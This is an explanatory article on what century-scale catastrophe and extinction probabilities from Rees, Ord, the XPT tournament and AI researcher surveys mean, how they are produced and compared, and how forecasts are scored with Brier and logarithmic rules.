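# Can public figures' century-scale catastrophe odds ever be scored or calibrated?

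## What a catastrophe probability means and how forecasts are scored

Scientists, survey organisers and official reviewers sometimes estimate the probability that civilisation will collapse, or humanity die out, within about a century. Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave one of the best-known estimates in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). He put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive to the end of the twenty-first century.

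Journalists still repeat the number, though often for a different event. Yetman (2026) quoted Rees's sentence accurately, but under the headline *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. The website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute that Rees co-founded, carries a magazine introduction that turns the figure into a risk of around 50% of "human extinction by 2100" (*The Economist: Will humans wipe out humanity?*, 2019). The change began on the book's own cover. Tickell (2003), in the sceptical review *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, gave the subtitle as "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival" and blamed the publishers for wanting to frighten people.

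Rees wrote about a civilisation, but the retellings are about a species. They also omit "no better than", which set an upper limit on the odds of survival. Someone who put those odds at one in ten could agree with Rees's sentence but not with the magazine's.

Rees has mostly kept to the milder event. In a 2017 interview with Hulme, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, he said of the figure that "we can't really calculate it", and restated it as at least a 50% risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization". In the Futures Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he found it very hard to think of any catastrophe that would kill every human being. But readers who took him to mean extinction had some basis for it in his own words. In an article ahead of the book's publication, he warned both of a society that "corrodes and regresses" and of generations that might foreclose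 life's "human and posthuman future".

### Which catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans, or of nearly all. Researchers who ask for a probability of extinction usually need a threshold, and the most elaborate such study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), used a world population below 5,000. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT in 2022, the 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record on short-term forecasting questions.

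Even extinction needs a careful definition. The philosopher Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry must be about premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species with the same capacity for thought and feeling.

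Existential catastrophe is a wider category that covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might take lasting control of the whole world. On one of the definitions Greaves considers, an observer living just after such a takeover could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall and the loss would then not be permanent.

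The philosopher Toby Ord used this wider term in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Much like Rees's number, Ord's has been presented as a chance of extinction. Stern (2023) reported Ord's phrase correctly in the text, but the article's title is *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large stated share of humanity, but authors set different thresholds. The XPT's threshold was the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, also cites a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1–5% of the world's population, which meets the lower threshold but falls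 far short of the XPT's.

A setback to civilisation, which Rees seems to have had in mind, has no agreed threshold. Such a setback might mean a decade without reliable electricity, or the loss of most cities. Many setbacks would kill far fewer than one person in ten.

The choice of event can affect a probability more than the choice of forecaster. XPT superforecasters gave about a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and 1% for extinction. The experts gave 20% and 6%, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). For nuclear weapons alone, the superforecasters' medians were 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, so a journalist who confused the two terms would misstate the probability by a factor of more than fifty.

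### What kind of probability

What does it mean to say that a clearly defined event has a probability of 50%, or one in six? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives everyday examples of such statements, including that there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and that a radium atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year. The radium statement has an obvious reading, which is that in a very large number of radium atoms, about 4 in every 10,000 will decay within a year. On this view, a probability is a frequency, meaning the share of some large class of similar cases in which the event happens.

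The other reading treats probability as a degree of belief. Someone who gives rain a probability of 30% would think a ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth about 30p. The probability depends on the person and their evidence, and two people may hold different ones without either having made a mistake in logic.

The twenty-first century will happen only once, and a strict frequency view gives no probability to a single case, as Wikipedia's *Probability interpretations* notes. A forecaster could compare this century with earlier ones, and human survival through all of them is decent evidence about asteroids and volcanoes. But no century before the twentieth had nuclear weapons, and none had the engineered pathogens that worry Rees. Deciding whether the earlier centuries are similar enough to count takes judgement, so the forecaster is back to degrees of belief. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes the same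 point about species: biologists know of many extinctions, but humans are so unlike other animals that "we have no similar extinctions to draw on".

Frequencies can still inform the belief. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, and an estimate of the odds of extinction by asteroid should start there. But there is no frequency for the steps that follow, from the impact to the death of the last survivors of a technological society.

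Some statisticians would say that catastrophe probabilities are not unusual in depending on judgement. *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) reproduces a passage in which David Spiegelhalter argues that any numerical probability, including a weather forecast, is "a construction based on personal or collective judgements and (often doubtful) assumptions". That seems right, but weather forecasts still differ from century-scale catastrophe odds because they can be checked against the weather every day.

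Logic places some constraints on degrees of belief. Every premature extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. Eliciting the probabilities is a separate problem. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the XPT's figures might be too high or too low for that reason.

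### From one year to a hundred

Some authors state an annual risk, meaning the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Others state century odds, the probability that it happens within about 100 years or by 2100. Converting one to the other takes a line of arithmetic. If the annual risk is *h*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. To get through a century, humanity has to get through a hundred such years in a row, so the century odds are

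P = 1 − (1 − h)^100

| Annual risk | Century odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| 1% | about 63% |
| 2% | about 87% |

Multiplying the annual risk by a hundred is nearly right for small risks but badly wrong for larger ones. At 2% a year, it would give 200%. Solving the formula for the annual risk gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100). A 50% chance of collapse over a hundred years corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.69%, or 1 in 145. Ord's one in six corresponds to about 0.18%, or 1 in 550.

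This helps when two estimates have different end dates. Ord's century runs to 2120, while the XPT's questions stop at 2100. If the superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 reflects a steady risk, extending it to a full hundred years raises it only to about 1.3%. The extra two decades therefore explain almost none of the gap between that estimate and Ord's one in six. Ord's wider definition may explain some of it, but no formula converts between definitions.

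Assuming that the annual risk is steady is often a mistake. A risk of 2% a year for twenty years, followed by complete safety, gives century odds of about 33%, and so does a constant risk of 0.4% a year. The two would call for very different policies, and a reader cannot tell from the century figure alone which one the forecaster had in mind.

When a forecaster is unsure of the annual risk, the correct century figure is the average of the century odds implied by each possible risk. Say a forecaster thinks the annual risk is steady and equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The century odds are then 9.5% or 87%, which average about 48%. Averaging the annual risks first gives 1.05% a year and century odds of about 65%, which is too high because the forecaster doesn't believe the risk is 1.05% every year.

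### How to score a forecaster

A forecast can be scored only after it resolves, meaning that someone settles the question as yes or no under criteria fixed in advance. Some XPT questions will resolve soon. For example, participants forecast how many public health emergencies of international concern with at least 10,000 deaths there would be by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists this among the predictions the institute will track. Rees's sentence about civilisation has no criteria for resolving it, although his later bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker on a biological disaster did.

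Suppose a weather forecaster predicts the chance of rain on ten mornings. On five of them the sky looks wet, so the forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, and it rains on four. On the other five the sky looks dry, so the forecaster gives rain a 20% chance, and it rains on one.

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It rained on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain and on 20% of the days given a 20% chance. But calibration alone can be easy to achieve. It rained on five of the ten days, so a rival who said 50% every morning would also have been perfectly calibrated. The rival lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The first forecaster gave an average chance of rain of 68% on the days when it rained and 32% on the days when it stayed dry,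 while the rival gave 50% on both.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over the ten days, the forecaster gets eight scores of 0.04 and two of 0.64, which total 1.60 and average 0.16.

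The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are again better. In eight of the ten cases, the forecaster gave the actual outcome 80%, which scores 0.22. In the other two, the forecaster gave it 20%, which scores 1.61. The average is 0.50.

Here is how some other forecasters would have done on the same ten days:

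| Forecast on wet-looking / dry-looking days | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.20 | infinite |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Each score in the Brier column has three parts. Someone who knew only that it rains half the time would score 0.25. Telling wet-looking days from dry-looking ones lowers the score by 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap between each group's frequency of rain and the overall 50%. Poor calibration then raises it by 0.01 for the forecaster who is 10 points too confident and by 0.04 for the one who is 20 points too confident.

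The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. If an event occurs after one person gave it a chance of one in a thousand and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8.

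Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score by reporting the probability they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Since lower scores are better, the forecaster would have an incentive to exaggerate.

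Scoring needs a clear event, an outcome that someone can observe, and many comparable forecasts. Daily rain forecasts meet all three conditions. The forecaster can define rain as a certain depth of water in a certain gauge, a technician can read the gauge the next morning, and there is another forecast every day. Ten days are too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% on five days has only about a 41% chance of seeing rain on exactly four of them.

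## Odds that public figures, surveys and tournaments reached by judgement

Most of the best-known century odds are judgements that people reached after considering the risks for anywhere from a few minutes to several years. Rees reached his fifty-fifty odds this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also relied on judgement when he wrote in a 2002 paper on existential risks that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided". He called this a subjective opinion and gave no end date for it.

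Many of the recent estimates concern AI alone. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports three. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Elon Musk put the odds of "annihilation" at 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote on X that he personally saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

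Other specialists are much further apart. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's probability of AI doom as 0% and Hinton's as about 50%. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, at almost 100%. Hadshar lists James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, as giving a 0.0005% chance (one in 200,000) of extinction from AI by 2120.

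Surveys and forecasting websites pool many judgements and report the median (the middle answer) or the mean. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, polled people at a conference in 2008. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The forecasting website Metaculus keeps a running estimate from its users. A contributor to the online discussion *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* points out that the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in its analysis of climate policy.

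| Who | When | Event | Horizon | Number | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2002 | Existential catastrophe | None stated | At least 25% | Subjective opinion |
| Martin Rees | 2003 | End of present civilisation | By 2100 | At least 50% | Personal judgement |
| Stern Review | 2007 | Extinction | Each year | 0.1% | Assumption in an economic model |
| Future of Humanity Institute survey | 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 19% (median) | Informal conference questionnaire |
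| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 1 in 6 | Personal estimates of separate risks |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% (median) | Forecasts after debate |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% (median) | Forecasts after debate |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | 5% (mean) | Pooled online forecasts |
| James Fodor | 2020 | Extinction from AI | By 2120 | 0.0005% | Critique of Ord's book |
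| XPT experts on AI | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) | Forecasts after debate |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Forecasts after debate |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 5% (median) | Online questionnaire |
| Yann LeCun | By 2025 | AI "doom", undefined | None stated | 0% | Personal judgement |
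| Elon Musk | 2025 | "Annihilation" by AI | None stated | 20% | Interview remark |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI going "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% | Interview remark |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI killing all humans | Within 10 years | More than 10% | Personal view, posted on X |

### Which numbers can be compared

The two XPT groups answered identical questions in the same months, so their medians can be compared directly. The 2008 survey and Metaculus also concern extinction by 2100, so all four estimates (19%, 6%, 5% and 1%) can be compared, with some allowance for the different years and for Metaculus's inclusion of near-extinction.

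Ord's one in six isn't comparable with estimates of extinction, because it is only an upper bound on that risk. Bostrom's 25% has the same problem and also has no end date. Even so, *The Economics of p(doom)* restates Ord's figure as a probability of human extinction by 2100 and puts it next to the Metaculus estimate, as if both were answers to the same question.

An estimate for a short period sets a minimum for any longer period that contains it. If Hubinger gives AI a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, Hubinger must also give it more than 10% by 2100. That is over three times the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts, a contrast Anderson draws. But the decade figure doesn't determine Hubinger's odds for the century. A steady risk of 10% a decade would come to about 65% over a century, while someone who thought most of the risk fell in the next ten years might give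 a century figure only slightly above 10%.

Musk's and Amodei's numbers can't be ranked. Amodei's is higher, but it is the chance that AI goes "really, really badly", which could still leave most people alive. LeCun's 0% probably means "too small to bother with", which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how much the event and the end date can matter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI. The worried group gave AI a 25% chance of causing extinction by 2100, 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous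 was therefore about timing.

### How Ord reached one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated roughly how likely each risk was to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The largest estimate was 1 in 10, for AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. Ord gave 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 to other human-made risks, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes got 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroids and comets 1 in a million.

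These add up to about 19%. Addition slightly overstates the total, because it counts twice any future in which two of the risks would have struck. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is one minus the chance of escaping them all:

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × …) ≈ 18%

Ord's one in six is 16.7%, so the total roughly follows from the parts.

More than half of Ord's total of one in six comes from AI. Replacing his AI estimate with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, and keeping the rest of his list, would lower the total to about 9%. The risks with the best data contribute almost nothing. Stern, a data scientist (not the economist of the Stern Review), cites a calculation from the record of impacts on the Moon that puts the probability of an extinction-sized asteroid strike at about 1/300 of Ord's figure. Using that estimate instead would leave the total at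 one in six.

Ord asked readers to treat the numbers as orders of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The total, one in six, would be about 47% if every number were three times too low and about 6% if every number were three times too high. Ord also tried to include the effect of future efforts to reduce the risks in the estimates. In a 2024 essay, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed how the risks had changed since the book, with better news on climate and worse on nuclear weapons, but did not give a new total.

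Stern suggests reading Ord's numbers as a ranking, since there is no evidence that their absolute values are right. This is a sensible way to use rough estimates, but other forecasters don't agree with the ranking either. Hadshar sets Ord's figures beside those of the XPT superforecasters:

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | XPT superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
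| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord considers engineered pathogens about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters consider them about one-seventh as dangerous. Ord's wider definition might explain some of the difference, if an engineered pandemic is more likely than a nuclear war to leave survivors who never recover, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

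The superforecasters' medians for the separate risks add up to less than half of their 1% for all causes. Medians don't have to add up, and the list may leave out some dangers, but the forecasters clearly didn't reach their total by adding up the parts.

### The 2008 conference survey

Before Ord's book, people who wanted a number for extinction often used 19%. It was the median answer to a questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave to participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, describes it as an informal survey of researchers in the field. The original write-up does not give the number of respondents, but MichaelA found a later catalogue of estimates, by Simon Beard and colleagues, that puts it at 13. If all 13 answered the question on extinction, the median is the seventh-highest answer, so 19%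 may be one person's guess.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the survey's results with caution. They left out blank answers, though they acknowledged that some might have meant zero. The survey did not correct for who chose to respond, and the respondents had no calibration training beforehand. MichaelA also quotes the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later called the estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable".

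*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a paper that forecasts extinction from the number of humans who have lived so far, omits these warnings and describes the survey as a study that "arrived at a risk factor of 19%". It cites this figure next to Rees's fifty-fifty, which it too turns into a probability of extinction, and presents its own forecast of 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. The 19% is the median answer on a conference questionnaire, but a reader could easily take it as independent support for the paper's forecast.

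Nobody seems to have counted all the citations of the 2008 survey, but there are many examples. MichaelA found it in three articles by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought it likely that most readers of the post had come across its estimates, and believed they had influenced MichaelA's own career choice. The person who started the discussion in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* had been telling people that the chance of extinction was about 10%, or 5–19%, based on the survey, the Stern Review and a 2018 Vox article. The Vox article cited the survey and gave a range of "5 to 19 percent", but the questioner could not work out where the 5% came from.

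The Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century, was a poor choice of second source because, according to Beard, it was never meant as an estimate of how likely extinction is. Beard explained in the same discussion that Nicholas Stern needed the number for discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people merely because they live later, so his main remaining reason to discount was that there might be no later people. On Beard's reading, Stern picked the highest extinction risk that would not sound alarmist. Beard pointed out that about 0.8% of people in the United Kingdom die each year, so a 0.1% annual risk of extinction would account for more than a tenth of a person's expected risk of death, which Beard thought might be reasonable.

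Two sources that agree may have borrowed from each other or from the same questionnaire. Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA, collected as many estimates as possible in a database, partly to stop readers from relying on one or two, but warns there that the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent" because many estimators had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

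The XPT was meant to improve on questionnaires. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock began planning it in 2021, after *The Precipice* and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and spent about six months on definitions. For AI alone, participants got roughly three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, which can't be right, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI. Most of the experts were at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, where they worked on the risks.

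Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again. Finally, each merged team saw another team's forecasts and discussion and could revise its own forecasts one last time. Between June and October 2022, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, many of which had several end dates.

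The institute promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Nobody could score forecasts for later dates in time to pay anyone, so for those dates participants also predicted what the other participants would say and earned rewards for getting that right. To reward persuasion, the institute paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

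These were the final medians for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists, and only about 30 of them answered. Other specialist groups were smaller. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament had only about ten experts on nuclear weapons.

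The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active participants. Extinction from AI was one of the few questions on which forecasts moved somewhat. The superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger was reluctant to credit the debate even for this change, since the experts might have been reacting to news about AI safety during those months.

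Some participants blamed the format for how little changed. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Karger described an exchange in which an expert relied on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, after which the two made no progress.

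A better format might not have helped much. The 22 people in the later AI project each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on a more structured debate, and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but they hardly converged either. One possible reason is that people judged each risk by a general view of how fragile the world is, which an argument about one technology is unlikely to change. In the XPT, participants who gave high odds for AI also tended to give high odds for pathogens and nuclear weapons, even though these technologies are very different.

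Clancy treats the XPT as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe because it combined expertise, forecasting records, debate and incentives. It is a large improvement on asking 13 people at a conference, but mainly in its procedure. Its participants still disagreed widely, and by Clancy's calculation the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. The forecasts are also dated. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since found that both groups underestimated AI progress.

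### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT had about 30 AI experts. Grace and her colleagues surveyed far more for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded in late 2023.

The survey had three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and different respondents saw different versions:

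| Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A newspaper could accurately report from the same answers that AI researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). The median describes a typical researcher's answer. Both figures cover extinction as well as futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The XPT experts' 3% covers only extinction, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

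The effect of the wording is harder to excuse. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the third event cannot be more probable than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the groups were large and similar, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control gave respondents a specific story to imagine, and the story seemed more probable than the vaguer event that contains it. The hundred-year limit did not change the median. Either these researchers think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or many of them did not give the deadline much thought.

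Wording had an even larger effect on the same survey's question about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though the second milestone ought to follow fairly soon after the first.

Some of the disagreement among researchers may come from what they have read. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2025 survey by Severin Field, which found that experts' estimates depended partly on how familiar they were with the main arguments in AI safety. This doesn't settle who is right. Reading the arguments may have alarmed people, or people who were already alarmed may have sought them out.

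### Percentages, odds and round numbers

The largest known effect of question format comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have surveyed the public online instead, with less effort.

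The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten events with known low probabilities for comparison and having them answer as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The institute had given them no new information about nuclear weapons, pathogens or AI.

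Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which of the two changes mattered more. One thought the format was responsible, because people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in elections, and mostly see "1 in X" odds for lotteries, so each format suggests a different range of answers. Another expected the examples to matter more, because they showed people very small numbers. Karger's follow-up work gives the second reader some support. When the institute removed the smallest of the reference probabilities, several people chose the smallest one left.

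Those people were probably choosing the lowest number on offer to say that extinction was very unlikely, rather than estimating its probability. People can choose high numbers in the same way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about extinction from AI. When the interviewer asked if that meant there was no chance at all, Khan said it was not zero, but maybe 15%.

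The public's answers are so sensitive to the format that neither 1 in 15 million nor the other estimate deserves much weight. Experts' and superforecasters' answers may be more stable. An employee of the institute argued in the same discussion that most of the experts already had settled views, and that superforecasters are more at ease with probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the superforecasters' numbers enormously. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

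The public's answers to other questions were not consistent either. Williams reports that college graduates gave a median year of 2500 for human extinction and a median of 9 billion for the number of people still to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people would be born in about 70 years. Williams cites a projection in which at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200, even though fertility falls well below today's level. The respondents presumably picked answers that each sounded plausible without checking one against the other.

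People who answer in percentages also tend to choose round numbers. The medians in the surveys of AI researchers are 5% and 10%. Rounding makes little difference in the middle of the scale, where a forecaster who believes 23% and says 25% changes the estimate by less than a tenth of its value. Near zero, the rounding error can be much larger than the estimate itself. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 and rounds it up to 1%, the lowest whole percentage above zero, has multiplied it by a hundred.

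The Brier score would barely penalize this. Its expected penalty for misreporting a belief is the square of the gap between the belief and the report. That is 0.0004 for a forecaster who rounds 23% to 25%, but only about 0.0001 for one who rounds 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold exaggeration. Forecasters who have trained on ordinary questions with Brier scores have therefore had little reason to learn to distinguish one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, which is most of what a reader wants to know when probabilities are this small.

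### Who chooses to answer

Taking part in the XPT meant spending dozens of hours thinking about the end of the world, which most people don't want to do. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't consider these risks serious and would rather do other things, such as crosswords. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and even their 1% may overstate the view of the whole group.

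The experts' odds could be biased in either direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the most concerned experts may have stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found in the full results that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have promoted work on existential risk for years, so they are likely to give higher odds than other academics. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

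A small change in who answers can move a median this close to zero. After the tournament, the institute sent participants a further survey, and Hadshar reports what those who replied had forecast in the tournament itself. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88 who had answered the original question. Among the AI experts, the median was 2% for the 21 who replied and 3% for all 29. No forecasts had changed, so leaving out ten superforecasters was enough to lower their group's median by two-fifths.

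## Odds calculated from records, rates and chains of events

Some forecasters calculate their odds from an annual rate, a historical record or a list of steps, and publish the calculation. Readers can then check the arithmetic and dispute the inputs, which they cannot do with Rees's fifty-fifty or the median answer to a questionnaire. The arithmetic is usually sound, but in most of these calculations at least one input is also a judgement, and that input often determines the result.

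### Gross's 35 years

In an April 2026 interview with Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, the physicist David Gross said, "Due to the danger of nuclear war, you have about 35 years." Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, said that even after the Cold War there were estimates of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. Since then, he said, the arms-control treaties have disappeared, a major war has begun in Europe, and India and Pakistan have almost gone to war. He thought 2% a year was now more likely and called 35 years the "expected lifetime" at that rate.

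If the chance of nuclear war is 2% every year, the chance of *n* years without one is 0.98^n. This falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34.3

The median wait is therefore 34 or 35 years, so a war is as likely to come before then as after. This is equivalent to the half-life of radioactive atoms. The mean wait is 1/0.02 = 50 years, because the cases in which war comes very late pull the average up. An editorial note in the interview wrongly calls 35 years the average time until a war.

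| Annual risk of nuclear war | Median wait | Mean wait | Chance of 50 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 years | 200 years | 78% |
| 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 61% |
| 2% | 34 years | 50 years | 36% |
| 3% | 23 years | 33 years | 22% |

Gross also told Ghose that the chances of living another 50 years were "very small". But at a rate of 2% a year, there is a 36% chance of no nuclear war in that time, and some people would survive a war, so his claim doesn't follow from the rate.

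The weakest step is the move from 1% to 2%, which halves the expected wait. Gross gave reasons for thinking the danger had grown, but none for thinking it had doubled rather than risen by a quarter or fivefold. He called the 2% figure "crude" and "not a rigorous estimate", said he would like to have a solid one, and suspected it was too low.

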